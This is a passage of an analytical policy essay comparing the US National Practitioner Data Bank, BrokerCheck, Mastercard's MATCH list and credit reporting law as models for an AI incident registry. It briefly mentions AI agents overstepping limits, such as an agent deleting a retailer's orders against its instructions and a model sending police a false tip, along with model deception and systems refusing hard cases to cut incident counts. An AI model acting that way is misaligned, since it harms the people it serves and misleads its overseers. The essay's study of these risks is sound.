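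When a hospital reports that a doctor resigned while under investigation, the NPDB expects it to have evidence, such as committee minutes, that the investigation had already begun. This protects doctors from invented investigations, but it also lets the hospital influence whether a resignation is reportable by deciding when to open an investigation. The hospital also doesn't report anything if a doctor's temporary privileges expire during an investigation, provided they were for a fixed term with no chance of renewal.

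Some departures go unreported even when no loophole seems to cover them. *Hospitals Underreport to NPDB, Creating Doubt* (2022) describes a health system that agreed to pay more than $22 million over allegations that two spine surgeons had performed unnecessary operations. The system had commissioned analyses of both surgeons' work, placed them on leave and let them resign during it, but did not report either resignation to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB). It probably had to report both, because the NPDB counts a targeted inquiry as an investigation.

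### The corporate shield

Malpractice payment reports cover individual practitioners, so a hospital can protect a surgeon by keeping his name out of the settlement, a practice critics call the "corporate shield". If a patient sues both of them, the hospital's lawyers can ask the patient to drop the surgeon from the case, and the hospital then pays in its own name. The patient has little reason to refuse because the payment is the same.

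In June 2025 the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) reminded its users that a payment must still be reported if the parties agree to it on condition that the patient drops the doctor from the claim. The exceptions include settlements on behalf of a business with several practitioners, and cases in which the patient had already dropped the doctor without any condition or promise of payment. Whether a payment is reported therefore depends largely on what the lawyers put in writing, or on whether the patient's lawyer named the doctor in the first place.

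HRSA proposed a rule to close the loophole in 1998 and withdrew it in 2009 without explanation, according to Public Citizen's *‘Corporate Shield’ Loophole Violates Federal Law and Jeopardizes Patient Safety* (2014). Public Citizen petitioned for a rule requiring a report on every practitioner for whom a payment is made, even if the patient never sued that person. It had to sue in July 2016 to get an answer, and HRSA refused the petition that September, according to Legal Reader's *HRSA Refuses to Close the “Corporate Shield” Loophole for Malpractice Reporting* (2016). But under such a rule, if six people contributed to an error on a ward, somebody would have to decide on whose behalf the hospital had paid, and the payment trigger is useful largely because it avoids such judgments.

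Nobody knows how many reports the shield prevents. Bullock (2001), in *The National Practitioner Data Bank*, said it could be thousands. *The Practice of Cranial Neurosurgery and the Malpractice Liability Environment*, which used the NPDB's payment data for 2005 to 2010, describes the resulting bias as limited.

More recent figures are consistent with a growing problem. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* (Bettis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) counts reports of payments for errors such as leaving an object inside a patient or operating on the wrong body part. These reports fell by an average of 4.1% a year from 2004 to 2025. Their share of all physicians' malpractice reports also fell, from 3.98% to 3.05%, so the general decline in malpractice payments can't explain the whole drop.

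Surgeons may have become more careful. But a smaller share of American physicians now work in private practice (42.2% in 2024, down from 60.1% in 2012), and a hospital can more easily settle in its own name for a surgeon it employs. Hospitals can voluntarily report objects left in patients to the Joint Commission, which accredits them, and these reports rose from 105 in 2020 to 119 in 2024. The number of reports depends on hospitals' willingness to report, so the rise doesn't prove that surgeons are leaving more objects behind. Bettis and colleagues conclude that the NPDB's public data can't show whether errors fell or hospitals changed how they settle.

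*The Distortive Effect of the National Practitioner Data Bank on Medical Malpractice* (Maliha, 2019) lists several smaller ways to avoid a record in the NPDB. A hospital can pay a patient who has complained only in conversation, because the reporting rule applies only to written claims. A doctor can waive the bill or, since a court ruling in 1993, pay the patient out of personal funds. The two sides can also go to mediation before the patient files a complaint. Some of these methods would fail if the patient had emailed to ask for money, because the NPDB counts a demand in any written form as a claim.

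### Fighting claims instead of settling

In 1986, witnesses for community hospitals and the American Medical Association warned Congress that doctors would fight small claims to keep their records clean. Some witnesses suggested a minimum of $10,000 to $25,000 for reportable payments, but Congress set no minimum.

*Impact of the National Practitioner Data Bank on Resolution of Malpractice Claims* (Waters, Studdert and colleagues, 2003) compared claims from before and after the data bank opened. It measured how many claims ended without payment, how many went to trial, how long they took and what the defence cost, and it compared payments on claims where negligence was likely with those where it was unlikely. After the data bank opened, doctors and their insurers became less likely to settle, especially for amounts under $50,000, and a smaller proportion of questionable claims seems to have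 been paid. Because the data bank opened nationwide on a single day, a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate its effect from other changes in medicine and law at the time.

The result counts in favour of the registry if the claims that doctors now fight are mostly bad ones. To take an invented example, suppose that patients file 100 claims, of which 40 involve negligence and 60 don't:

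| | Before the registry | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent cases paid (of 40) | 30 | 28 |
| Other cases paid (of 60) | 20 | 10 |
| Share of other cases correctly left unpaid (specificity) | 67% | 83% |
| Share of payments that involve negligence | 60% | 74% |

Insurers waste less money on weak claims, and a payment in the registry becomes a better sign of negligence. But two injured patients who would have been paid now get nothing, and others may wait longer. The registry also loses two records it should have.

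Waters and Budetti, two of the researchers, suggested in *The National Practitioner Data Bank* (2004) that paying fewer weak claims might reduce unnecessary tests and slow the rise in insurance premiums. Maliha points out that the same study found higher defence costs, which often raise premiums. Both effects are plausible, and the study's results don't show which is larger.

Maliha also describes a case in which the delay was plainly harmful. A girl was born with a nerve injury that permanently paralysed her right arm. The insurer recommended a settlement, but one of the doctors, Susan Kaufman, resisted because she feared that a record would make her lose hospital privileges and future insurance. The New Jersey court that heard the dispute noted that she would be satisfied with a settlement as long as her reported share of responsibility was zero. Everyone apparently thought the payment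 was reasonable, but the argument over the record delayed it.

Doctors' insurance partly determines whether they can refuse to settle a claim. Some policies require the doctor's consent to a settlement, while others let the insurer decide alone. Two surgeons facing identical claims could end up with different records because they bought different policies.

### Does reporting payments discourage honesty?

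Many hospitals now encourage doctors to tell patients about avoidable errors and offer compensation promptly. In *Candor about Adverse Events*, the bioethicist Haavi Morreim (2015) argues that the data bank hinders this. A hospital can fix the cause of an error only if it learns of the error, and the doctor involved is often the first to know. But admitting the error may lead to a written claim and a payment, and so to a permanent report, all of which the doctor may avoid by keeping quiet. Maliha notes that a hospital can apologise in its own name without creating such a record, so the registry gives doctors a reason to leave the apology to the hospital.

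The University of Michigan has perhaps the best-known programme of this kind. New malpractice claims there had fallen by more than 55% since 2001, and the money saved went towards better care. This success is awkward for Morreim's argument because it came while the NPDB was operating. The programme was not responsible for the entire fall, though. Bettis and colleagues cite a study in which the national rate of paid claims against doctors dropped by 55.7% between the mid-1990s and 2009–2014.

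*Bridging the Relational-Regulatory Gap*, a law review article, recommends repealing the duty to report malpractice payments. Waters and Budetti had earlier defended registries against the broader view that errors come from systems and that blaming individuals only silences them. They agreed that care depends on many people and machines, but said that sometimes one person is the problem, perhaps because of poor skills or an addiction. They also argued that American health care is too fragmented to count as a system, so without a registry the next hospital may never hear about that person.

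Their reply justifies keeping some record of individuals, but not necessarily of every payment. The case for recording payments is that insurers report them even when a hospital takes no action. Without these reports, the NPDB would depend heavily on hospitals, many of which seldom file anything. One compromise would exempt payments that follow a prompt admission of error, unless the same doctor accumulates several. Hospitals might then describe ordinary settlements as prompt admissions, so someone would have to check.

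### Choosing easier patients

A public score can change which patients doctors treat. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing heart bypass death rates for each hospital and surgeon. New York's bypass death rate fell, which looked like a success.

A hospital can lower its death rate without operating any better if it turns away severely ill patients. Suppose it operates on 800 routine heart patients, of whom 1% die, and 200 severely ill ones, of whom 10% die. It has 28 deaths among 1,000 patients, or 2.8%. If it turns away 150 of the severely ill patients, it has 13 deaths among 850, or 1.5%. The rate nearly halves, but the patients it turned away still have heart disease. Statisticians can adjust the rates for how ill patients are, as New York did, but a surgeon can see signs of danger that are missing from the data.

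In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) separated this selection from real improvement. They used national records of elderly patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme, to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They studied bypass patients, whom surgeons choose, and everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Turning away the sickest patients wouldn't improve the results for the whole heart attack group, because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack.

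After the two states began publishing report cards, the patients who had bypass surgery there were healthier than before, relative to those elsewhere. Sicker patients also became more likely to go to hospitals suited to them, which was useful. Overall, though, care cost more and patients did worse, particularly the sicker ones. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run. Their data ended in 1994, so surgeons and statisticians might have adapted later.

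The National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) is confidential and records malpractice payments and discipline, not death rates, so it probably puts less pressure on surgeons to avoid sick patients than public report cards on their death rates do. A registry that published each AI company's incident count would be more like the report cards.

### What AI companies might do

If a cancelled contract triggered a report, the software firm that lost the retailer's orders would probably offer a refund in return for ending the contract "by mutual agreement". A rule could instead require a report whenever a contract ends within 90 days of a serious incident, whatever the parties call the ending. That rule would also give a record to some firms whose contracts had expired as planned.

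AI companies have had reporting duties for only a short time, so there is little evidence of how they avoid them. The table marks each tactic as documented or conjectural.

| Move | Evidence | Trigger or duty that would defeat it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing or logging less | Conjecture | Compulsory tests and a minimum period for keeping logs | Staff time, storage and more private data that could leak |
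| Calling incidents "bugs" | Documented by one expert's account | A trigger based on what the system did | More trivial reports; inspectors need access to bug records |
| Sending analysis through lawyers | Documented as advice; extent unknown | A duty to file the basic facts, whoever analyses them | The facts may help people sue the company |
| Refusing hard but valuable uses | Conjecture | Incident rates for each type of job, published alongside the share of requests refused | Companies must disclose how customers use their products, and someone must grade the difficulty |
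| Narrowing a product's stated purpose | Conjecture | A trigger based on actual use | Developers must monitor customers, or customers must take on the duty |

McGregor describes companies that keep bug reports in place of incident records, though an engineer may call something a bug without meaning to avoid a record. To deal with the same problem, the NPDB requires hospitals to report any suspension that meets its criteria, whatever the hospital calls it. An AI registry could similarly require a report when an agent enters another company's system, even if the developer filed the event under "network configuration".

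Even if companies follow McGregor's advice and let their lawyers handle incidents, a law could still require them to file the time of each incident, the model version, the agent's permissions and the commands it sent. Other companies could learn from those facts, while the lawyers' opinions would stay confidential.

Companies are unlikely to stop testing just to avoid reports, since tests also help them find faults before customers do. They could more easily stop looking for one kind of behaviour. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some deception by their models, and a developer that never checks its logs for deception will rarely find any. Deleting logs sooner is easier still, because it also saves money and protects users' privacy, and a company can give those as its reasons. The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months once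 the postponed duties apply. That might be too short, since OpenAI seems to have taken about five months to notice the upload of October 2025.

Providers have a reason to narrow a system's stated purpose, because the EU Act classifies many systems by the purpose their provider intends. A vendor of software for ranking job applicants might therefore sell much the same program for "summarising CVs" and leave the ranking to its customers. The Act partly addresses this, since a customer who uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties. But a small employer may not realise that it now has a duty to report.

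Refusals are the hardest of these to detect, because nobody files a report about help that a system didn't give. Suppose a company whose chatbot advises people on welfare benefits starts sending everyone with a complicated case to a telephone line. Its incident count would fall. Some of them would get better advice from a person, but others would give up and lose money they were owed. To find out which was more common, researchers would have to follow everyone who asked for help, including those the chatbot turned away, much as Dranove and colleagues followed all the heart attack patients.

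## Errors, notice and the right to contest a record

Some of the reports that reach a registry are wrong. If a clerk picks the wrong code, a hospital in another state may read that a surgeon has lost his licence when his old hospital only wanted him to keep better notes. The surgeon needs a way to correct the record, but if the procedure is too lenient, careless people will use it to remove accurate records. The NPDB tends to keep reports. The registry of American stockbrokers spent years deleting complaints that it probably should have kept.

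### How often reports are wrong

In 2000 GAO audited the reports that the NPDB had received in September 1999. Hospitals had miscoded 23 of their 79 reports on doctors' privileges (29%). Several had used codes for action against a licence when they had only restricted what the doctor could do in their own hospital. Of 252 reports from state licensing boards, 11% were inaccurate or misleading about how severely or how many times a board had disciplined someone. One state reported the same licence surrender twice within a week.

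The problem with malpractice reports was missing information. GAO read 250 of them closely, and 239 left out whether anyone had considered if the doctor met the standard of care. A hospital reading such a report could not tell whether the claim had been weak or strong. More than a quarter of the reports left out the original diagnosis or procedure. The NPDB's software checked only that the description field contained text.

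GAO had no independent account of what the doctors had done, so it compared the codes in each report with the written description beside them. Someone who read the whole report could often have spotted the mistake. But a report would have passed the audit if its codes and description agreed in accusing the wrong surgeon, so the audit doesn't show how many doctors were falsely accused. It is also a quarter of a century old, and the error rates may have changed.

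Reporters fix some of their mistakes. Corrections made up 10.6% of reports, according to HRSA's *National Practitioner Data Bank 2006 Annual Report*, though a correction may only add a missing licence number.

Some corrections made matters worse. In September 1999 a hospital reported that it had restricted a doctor's privileges over poor record-keeping. The doctor replied that the hospital planned only to monitor his records. About a week later the hospital tried to cancel the report but used the wrong code, which recorded that the state had revoked his licence. When GAO queried the NPDB the following July, both entries were still there. In another case, a state admitted in February 2000 that it had wrongly reported revoking a doctor's licence. Five months later the NPDB was still sending out the original report, the only one it held on that doctor.

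### What a doctor can do about a report

The NPDB notifies doctors of a new report by posting a letter to the address the reporter supplied, according to its *What if I Disagree with My Report?*. A doctor who has moved away after losing his job may never receive it, though he can also pay to check his own record. The letter doesn't give him a chance to object before others see the report. This mattered less in 2006, when an average of 302 days passed before a health care organisation received a given report in response to a query. Now that hospitals can sign up for immediate notices, a doctor has little time to get a mistake corrected before his employer reads it.

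A practitioner's simplest response to a National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) report is to add a statement. *The harrowing impact of a report to the National Practitioner Data Bank*, in Physicians Practice, gives a limit of 400 words. The NPDB attaches the statement to the report and notifies every organisation that received the report in the past three years.

If he thinks the report is inaccurate or should never have been filed, he can also mark it as disputed. The NPDB tells the same organisations about the dispute but does not yet examine the report. NPDB's *Dispute Process* requires him first to try to settle the matter with the hospital for 60 days, or until the hospital refuses in writing. He can then ask for a review by the federal health department, which has delegated such reviews to the HRSA division that oversees the data bank. The division takes cases in the order they arrive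 and sets no deadline.

The reviewers check whether the reporting rules covered the hospital's action, and whether the report matches the hospital's written record of what it did and why. If the report fails either check, they ask the hospital to correct or withdraw it. A hospital that disagrees must produce evidence, and if it can't, the reviewers correct or void the report themselves. When they void a report, they tell everyone who received it in the past three years to destroy their copies.

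This works well for errors that can be settled by checking a document. In one of NPDB's *Examples of Dispute Resolution*, a hospital reports an indefinite suspension on its tenth day, then restores the doctor's privileges on the twentieth after a psychiatric evaluation finds nothing remarkable. The hospital has to void the report because the suspension lasted less than 30 days. In another, a licensing board's report mentions "patient harm" when the board had found only inappropriate communication, so the board has to change the report.

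A successful challenge can also backfire. One surgeon complained that a report of "improper and unprofessional conduct" did not describe his actions, which he considered essential to saving a patient's life. The reviewers agreed that the report was too vague. According to the corrected version, police had to restrain him after he became upset about waiting for an operating room, and two other surgeons had judged that the patient's injuries were not life-threatening.

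Few doctors take a dispute as far as a review. At the end of 2006, 14,282 reports were in dispute, including 13.5% of all reports on hospital privileges and 3.2% of malpractice reports. Only 59 requests for review arrived that year. Of the 1,785 requests the department had resolved since 1990, 79.1% left the report unchanged and 8.3% led the department to void it. Another 9.1% ended for other reasons, such as the hospital correcting its own report. The reviewers had no power to consider whether a report was fair, so these figures don't show how many of the challenged reports were fair.

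### What the review leaves out

The D.C. Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, quoted the regulation that limits these reviews. The department may not consider "the merits or appropriateness of the action" or whether the doctor got a fair procedure. It can't investigate whether a diagnosis was right, so X-rays and second opinions don't help the doctor. It also ignores discrimination claims, breaches of the hospital's by-laws and whether the doctor knew about an investigation. For a malpractice payment, it checks that the insurer paid but not whether the doctor did anything wrong.

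If a doctor's main objection is that she saw the patient only once and wasn't responsible for what happened, the NPDB doesn't rule on it. It records that the objection was outside the scope of the review and removes the dispute notice from the report.

A reasonable argument for these limits is that a small federal office can't retry every hospital's decision, and the hospital may already have held a hearing with witnesses and medical experts. But a doctor who resigns during an investigation usually leaves before any such hearing. The hospital doesn't have to prove that he was incompetent, and the department won't examine the question.

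### Why doctors lose in court

A doctor who loses the review can sue the department, but the judge will generally ask whether the department carried out its limited role reasonably. Habib Bhutta, a Maryland surgeon, let his privileges at Howard County General Hospital expire while the hospital was investigating possible misconduct. In December 2025 a federal court ruled that the NPDB had acted lawfully in keeping the hospital's report, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Physician Quality Clearinghouse Beats Adverse Report Claims* (2025). The NPDB did not have to consider whether the hospital had followed its own by-laws. Even if Bhutta was right that it had not, the statement that he left during an investigation could still be accurate.

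Other doctors have lost on similarly narrow grounds. Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Tennessee Upholds HHS’ Refusal to Void Data Bank Report* (2025) describes a September 2025 ruling in which a Tennessee court upheld reports about a physician whose hospital had lifted her suspension but not vacated it. Lifting a suspension lets a doctor return to work, while vacating it cancels the original decision, and only the second is a reason to void the report. Two more challenges failed within three days of each other in March 2023. In *Breda v. United States of America et al*, Judge Moss (2023) ruled for the government over a report from a veterans' hospital, and the doctor in *Satgunam v. HHS* (2023) lost over a report that a university had filed eleven years earlier.

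The most ambitious challenge was *Doe v. Rodgers*, in which a surgeon argued that the whole system was unconstitutional. According to the hospital's report, which a federal trial court quoted in *Doe et al v. Rodgers, M.H.A. et al* (2020), "Dr. Doe" accidentally removed part of a 14-year-old girl's fallopian tube while taking out her appendix on Friday 2 October 2009. The following Monday he agreed to stop operating while the hospital investigated, and on Wednesday he wrote to resign. The hospital filed the report in December.

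Doe's lawyer, Thomashower (2023), gave a different account in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, writing that the hospital had told Doe there was no investigation, and that New York's health department had found no departure from the standard of care. Doe had never previously faced discipline in more than 2,500 operations. The petition is one side's account, and a judge in a later case wrote that Doe "was found to have departed" from that standard. The department's review could not settle the disagreement, because the department wasn't allowed to judge the operation or whether an investigation was warranted.

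The trial court found plenty of evidence of an investigation in the ordinary sense, according to Epstein Becker Green's *SCOTUS Lets National Practitioner Data Bank Safeguards Stand*. Hospital officials had gathered documents, met the physicians involved, informed the state and organised a team to find the root cause of the error. The court added that reporting would vary between hospitals if an investigation counted only when it followed the hospital's own by-laws. The court's reading is sensible, but it gives doctors little warning. A search for root causes is often meant to fix a process, so a doctor may not realise that resigning during the search could lead to a permanent record.

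On the constitutional question, the court held that practising one's chosen profession is not a fundamental right. The law therefore needed only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and encouraging frank peer review was such an aim. An appeals court affirmed the decision in February 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case later that year. The Supreme Court turns away most petitions, and a refusal doesn't decide the merits, so Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, goes too far in describing the refusal as effectively confirming that the safeguards are constitutionally sufficient.

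Doe then asked the department to reconsider, using documents from his lawsuit against the hospital. The department told him that he was not eligible for reconsideration, but in court it said that it had examined his new evidence and found it inadequate. In January 2026, Judge Oldham (2026) held in *Doe v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* that an agency can't defend a decision with a reason it didn't give at the time. The department had also promised, in the NPDB's own guidebook, to decide such requests. Sixteen years after the hospital filed the report, the appeals court sent the case back without ruling on whether the report was accurate.

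How much protection a doctor should get depends partly on how readers use a report. The court in *Hoedt v. Vanderbilt* (2025), the Tennessee case, quoted the NPDB's description of itself as a flagging system, and a hospital that uses it that way will give the doctor a chance to explain himself. Doe's lawyer claims in the petition that hospitals nationwide refuse to hire anyone with a report like Doe's, which would make the report close to a ban. A defence lawyer writing in Physicians Practice also warns that insurers, specialty boards and other states' licensing boards may act on a report. A two-day conversation about an investigation that never finished seems a weak basis for such consequences.

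### Brokers who had complaints deleted

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight, runs BrokerCheck, a free public website that shows customers' complaints about brokers. A broker can have a complaint expunged, or permanently deleted, if arbitrators and then a court agree. The allegation must be false, clearly erroneous or factually impossible, or the broker must not have been involved.

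Arbitrators often heard only one side. A broker who wanted a customer complaint deleted from his record could bring the request against his own employer, which had little reason to oppose it. The customer might have settled years earlier and have nothing to gain by attending. In *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found that brokers won about 70% of these requests. At that rate, even if 40 of every 100 challenged complaints were false, arbitrators would have deleted at least 30 that were not false.

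Honigsberg and Jacob also found that brokers who had complaints deleted were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. If arbitrators had deleted only baseless complaints, these brokers should have behaved much like any others. Some of them may have sold riskier products or had more customers, and so attracted more complaints of every kind. Even so, customers choosing a broker would have wanted to know about the deleted complaints, because they predicted further misconduct.

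FINRA tightened the rules in October 2023. Three specially trained arbitrators, chosen at random, now decide expungement requests that brokers bring separately from a customer's case, and they must be unanimous. Brokers generally have two years to apply after a customer's case closes, or three years after a complaint is first reported if it never became a case. State regulators receive notice and can take part, so the arbitrators can hear from someone besides the broker. FINRA had already banned brokers from making a settlement depend on the customer's agreement not to oppose expungement. The study covers the older system, so brokers may well win less often now.

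For both Doe and the brokers' customers, nobody tested the other side's account. The NPDB's reviewers can't investigate beyond the hospital's records, and the arbitrators could consider any evidence but seldom heard from anyone who disagreed with the broker.

### A private blacklist of merchants

A company that supplies AI models is more like a payment processor than a hospital, since it can stop serving a customer. Payment processors already share records of the customers they drop. Mastercard runs a list called MATCH of businesses that have lost their card-processing accounts. If an acquirer, the bank that handles a business's card payments, closes the account for one of the listed reasons, it must add the business to MATCH within five days. Other acquirers must search the list before accepting a new business.

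Each entry has a reason code, and some codes are fairly objective. The one for excessive chargebacks applies when chargebacks exceed 1% of a merchant's Mastercard sales in a month and total at least $5,000. Chargebacks are payments reversed after a customer disputes them. Other codes, such as the one for breaking Mastercard's standards, leave the acquirer more room for judgment. Entries also name the merchant's main owners, which makes it harder for them to start again under a new company name, as the trucking firms did.

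Merchants have few ways to contest an entry. Mastercard does not hold hearings or check whether the acquirer was right. In general, only the acquirer that added a merchant can have it removed, either because the entry was a mistake or because a merchant listed for poor data security has since met the standard. Some merchants learn that they are on the list only when another bank turns them down. An acquirer may still accept a listed merchant, but many won't, and a shop that can't take cards may not survive. Entries expire after five years.

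### What credit reporting law adds

The US *Fair Credit Reporting Act* of 1970 gives people much stronger rights over the files that credit bureaus keep on them. A bureau must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. If someone disputes an item, the bureau has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if the person sends more information during that time. It must pass the dispute on to the lender or other source within five business days, and it must delete any item it can't verify.

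The credit rules put the burden of proof on the people who want to keep the record, so an entry should be removed if the lender has lost the paperwork for it. Under the NPDB's procedure, by contrast, a doctor has to submit documents showing that the report is wrong.

The Act also requires notice when a report is used against someone. A bank that refuses a loan because of a credit report must say so, name the bureau and tell the applicant how to get a free copy. An employer must give the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it, so that they can point out errors, such as an unpaid debt that belongs to another person with the same name. Most negative items expire after seven years and bankruptcies after ten, but criminal convictions can stay indefinitely.

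These rules have not made credit files accurate. In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, about one person in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute, and about one in twenty had errors serious enough to make a loan more expensive. Bureaus have often met their duty to investigate by asking the lender whether the item is right and accepting the answer.

The Act protects individuals, not companies. If a private registry sold employers records about named engineers, those engineers would probably have these rights, but a two-person software firm listed under its company name would not.

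| Record | Who decides a dispute | What they examine | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPDB report | The federal division that oversees the data bank | Whether the report fits the rules and the reporter's own documents | Never |
| Customer complaint on BrokerCheck | Arbitrators, then a court | Whether the complaint is true and involves the broker | Usually ten years after the broker leaves the industry |
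| MATCH entry | The acquirer that made it | Its own reasons for closing the account | After five years |
| Item in a credit file | The credit bureau, after asking the source | Whether the item is accurate and verifiable | After seven years in most cases |

### A small firm reported by its model supplier

Suppose the developer hears that the software firm's agent deleted four months of the retailer's orders. The developer closes the firm's account and files an entry that reads "access withdrawn for unsafe operation". The firm admits its login gave too much access. But it says it had told the agent to ask before deleting anything, and that the agent obeyed for months and stopped the day after the developer updated the model. If that is true, the developer is partly at fault and has a reason to blame the firm.

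The firm can't answer the entry without knowing what's in it, so the notice should give the date, the account, the exact model version, the rule the firm supposedly broke and a summary of the evidence. It should go to the verified owners as well as the company's address, since the firm may already have lost access to the account where it received the developer's messages. The registry could hold the entry back for ten working days to let the firm respond. If the developer thinks other customers are in immediate danger, the registry could publish it at once and mark it as unconfirmed. Anyone who later turns the firm down because of the entry should have to say so, as lenders do with credit reports.

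The evidence is harder to share because the developer's logs, which may show what the agent read and which commands it sent, may also reveal other customers' data or how the developer detects misuse. The firm should at least receive the records of its own account, including the model version and the instructions it gave. An independent reviewer could inspect the rest in confidence and tell the firm in general terms what it shows. If the developer won't let even the reviewer see the evidence, the registry should remove the entry, as with a debt that can't be verified. This rule would sometimes protect a careless firm, but without it a developer could make any accusation and withhold the proof as a trade secret.

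It wouldn't be enough for registry staff to check, roughly as the NPDB's reviewers do, whether the developer closed the account and described its reasons accurately. A software firm that loses its account has had no equivalent of a hospital hearing, and an automated system that flags suspicious activity may have made the decision. Someone independent of both companies should therefore be able to consider whether the firm operated the agent unsafely. The developer and the retailer should both be able to give evidence, so that the firm can't win unopposed the way many brokers did. A small fee, returned to firms that succeed, would discourage hopeless challenges without shutting out a business that has just lost its main supplier.

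A permanent entry makes little sense for a firm whose staff, tools and models may all be different in a few years. Five years, as in MATCH, is a reasonable starting point for a single incident, and the period should be longer if the firm has another. The firm should be able to add to its entry that it now uses separate logins for test data and live data. The anonymous account of how the orders were lost can stay in an incident registry for as long as engineers find it useful, because it does the firm no harm.

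Some developers sell their own agents and compete with the firms they supply, so a few reports may be malicious. A developer might also threaten to file a report unless a customer pays a disputed bill. Requiring evidence at filing would stop the crudest attempts, and reporters should have to identify themselves to the firm they report. The registry could fine developers that knowingly file false reports, and any legal immunity for reporters should exclude such reports. It could also publish how many of each developer's entries reviewers have overturned. One reversal out of two entries would mean very little, but 30 out of 100 would give the next customer good reason to doubt the rest.

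## Legal protection for those who report and share

A company can face legal action over an honest report it files. Suppose the software firm that lost the retailer's orders reports the deletion to a registry. A regulator could fine the firm over the deletion, and the retailer's lawyers could use the report to prove that the firm was careless. If the developer then reports that it has closed the firm's account, the firm could sue the developer for defamation. If several developers share such reports and all refuse to serve the firm, the firm could accuse them of an illegal boycott under antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. An engineer who reports the deletion against her employer's wishes could lose her job.

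Hoefer points out that a more candid report is riskier for the company, since it may show what the company knew and when. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information about incidents face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

Laws in other fields, and a few recent ones on AI, protect reporters against each of these risks, always with conditions.

| Risk to the reporter | Existing protection | Main condition | What it leaves open |
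|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty for the event | The US aviation regulator's waiver for pilots | An inadvertent violation, reported within ten days | Accidents, crimes and repeated violations |
| Use of the report in a lawsuit | Privilege under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | The hospital prepares the material for a patient safety organisation and sends it there | Medical charts and other original records |
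| A defamation claim by the subject | Immunity for reports to the NPDB under the 1986 Act | The reporter doesn't know that the report is false | The cost of defending a suit |
| An antitrust claim by the subject | Immunity for peer review under the 1986 Act | A reasonable belief, reached through a fair procedure | Injunctions and suits by the government |
| Retaliation by an employer | California's SB 53 and the EU's whistleblower directive | Reasonable grounds for the report | Many employees and many kinds of incident |

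### What the regulator promises pilots

NASA's reporting system for pilots depends on two promises from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA will not use a pilot's report to NASA as evidence against the pilot. If it learns of a violation another way, such as from a controller, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days. Pilots can prove they reported in time with the stamped slip that NASA sends back.

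The waiver covers only inadvertent violations that do not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. A pilot whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years cannot use it. Even when the waiver applies, the FAA gives up only the punishment and can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

It matters who receives the reports. The FAA ran the scheme when it began in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could ground them, so NASA took over in 1976.

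An AI regulator could copy most of this, but some of the conditions would cause disputes. The ten days run from when the pilot knew, or should have known, about the violation. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company found out in September. Anthropic would want the ten days to start in September, while the police might reply that it should have looked sooner. The exclusion for accidents could also cover events like the Hugging Face breach, which prompted other developers to find similar incidents of their own.

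Pilots also have a reason to fly carefully even when penalties are waived, because they are on board the plane. A developer is in much less danger when its agent enters somebody else's system, so waiving all penalties might make the developer less careful.

### When a company gains by reporting

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) shows how much a regulator should reduce the penalty for companies that report their own violations. A company that keeps quiet expects to pay, on average, the full penalty multiplied by the chance that the regulator discovers the violation. If the penalty is $10 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, that comes to $1 million. Charging self-reporters slightly less than $1 million therefore gives companies a financial reason to report.

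Deterrence hardly changes, because a company deciding how careful to be still expects a violation to cost it about $1 million. The regulator saves money because it needs fewer investigations. Suppose it learns of 200 violations a year without knowing who committed them, and must spend $50,000 investigating each one to catch one culprit in ten. If 150 of the culprits report themselves, the regulator can still spend $50,000 on each of the other 50 cases and save $7.5 million a year.

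The result doesn't justify a full amnesty. If a company expects to pay no fine after reporting a violation, the fine gives it no reason to prevent the violation.

Kaplow and Shavell's basic formula also leaves out private lawsuits, which may worry an AI company more than a fine does. Let L be what the company would lose in those lawsuits, s the penalty after reporting, and q the chance that the report reaches court and costs the company L. Assume too that a violation discovered by someone else leads to both the fine and the lawsuits. The company then gains by reporting only if:

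s + qL < p(F + L)

The figures below are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars. In every case p is 0.1, F is 10 and L is 50, so the expected cost of silence is 0.1 × (10 + 50) = 6.

| Chance that the report reaches court (q) | Expected cost of lawsuits after reporting (qL) | When reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | Never, even with no penalty |
| 0.12 | 6 | Break-even with no penalty |
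| 0.1 | 5 | If the penalty is below 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | If the penalty is below 3.5 |

When q is 0.5, waiving the fine is not enough to make the company report. The regulator would also have to pay the company more than $19 million. It could instead raise the fine for silence above $200 million, or find more than 41% of violations instead of 10%, but keeping reports out of court looks much easier.

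In the row where q is 0.1, q equals p, so the lawsuit terms on the two sides cancel. The company then reports if s is below pF, which is Kaplow and Shavell's original result. Injured people are no worse off on average, since they have the same one-in-ten chance of proving their case whether or not the company reports.

Stronger protection gives the company less reason to be careful. When q is 0.05 and the regulator charges nothing, the company expects to pay $2.5 million for a violation instead of $6 million. The regulator could restore deterrence by charging almost $3.5 million, but that money would normally go to the government, and the injured people would still expect to receive half as much as if the company had kept quiet.

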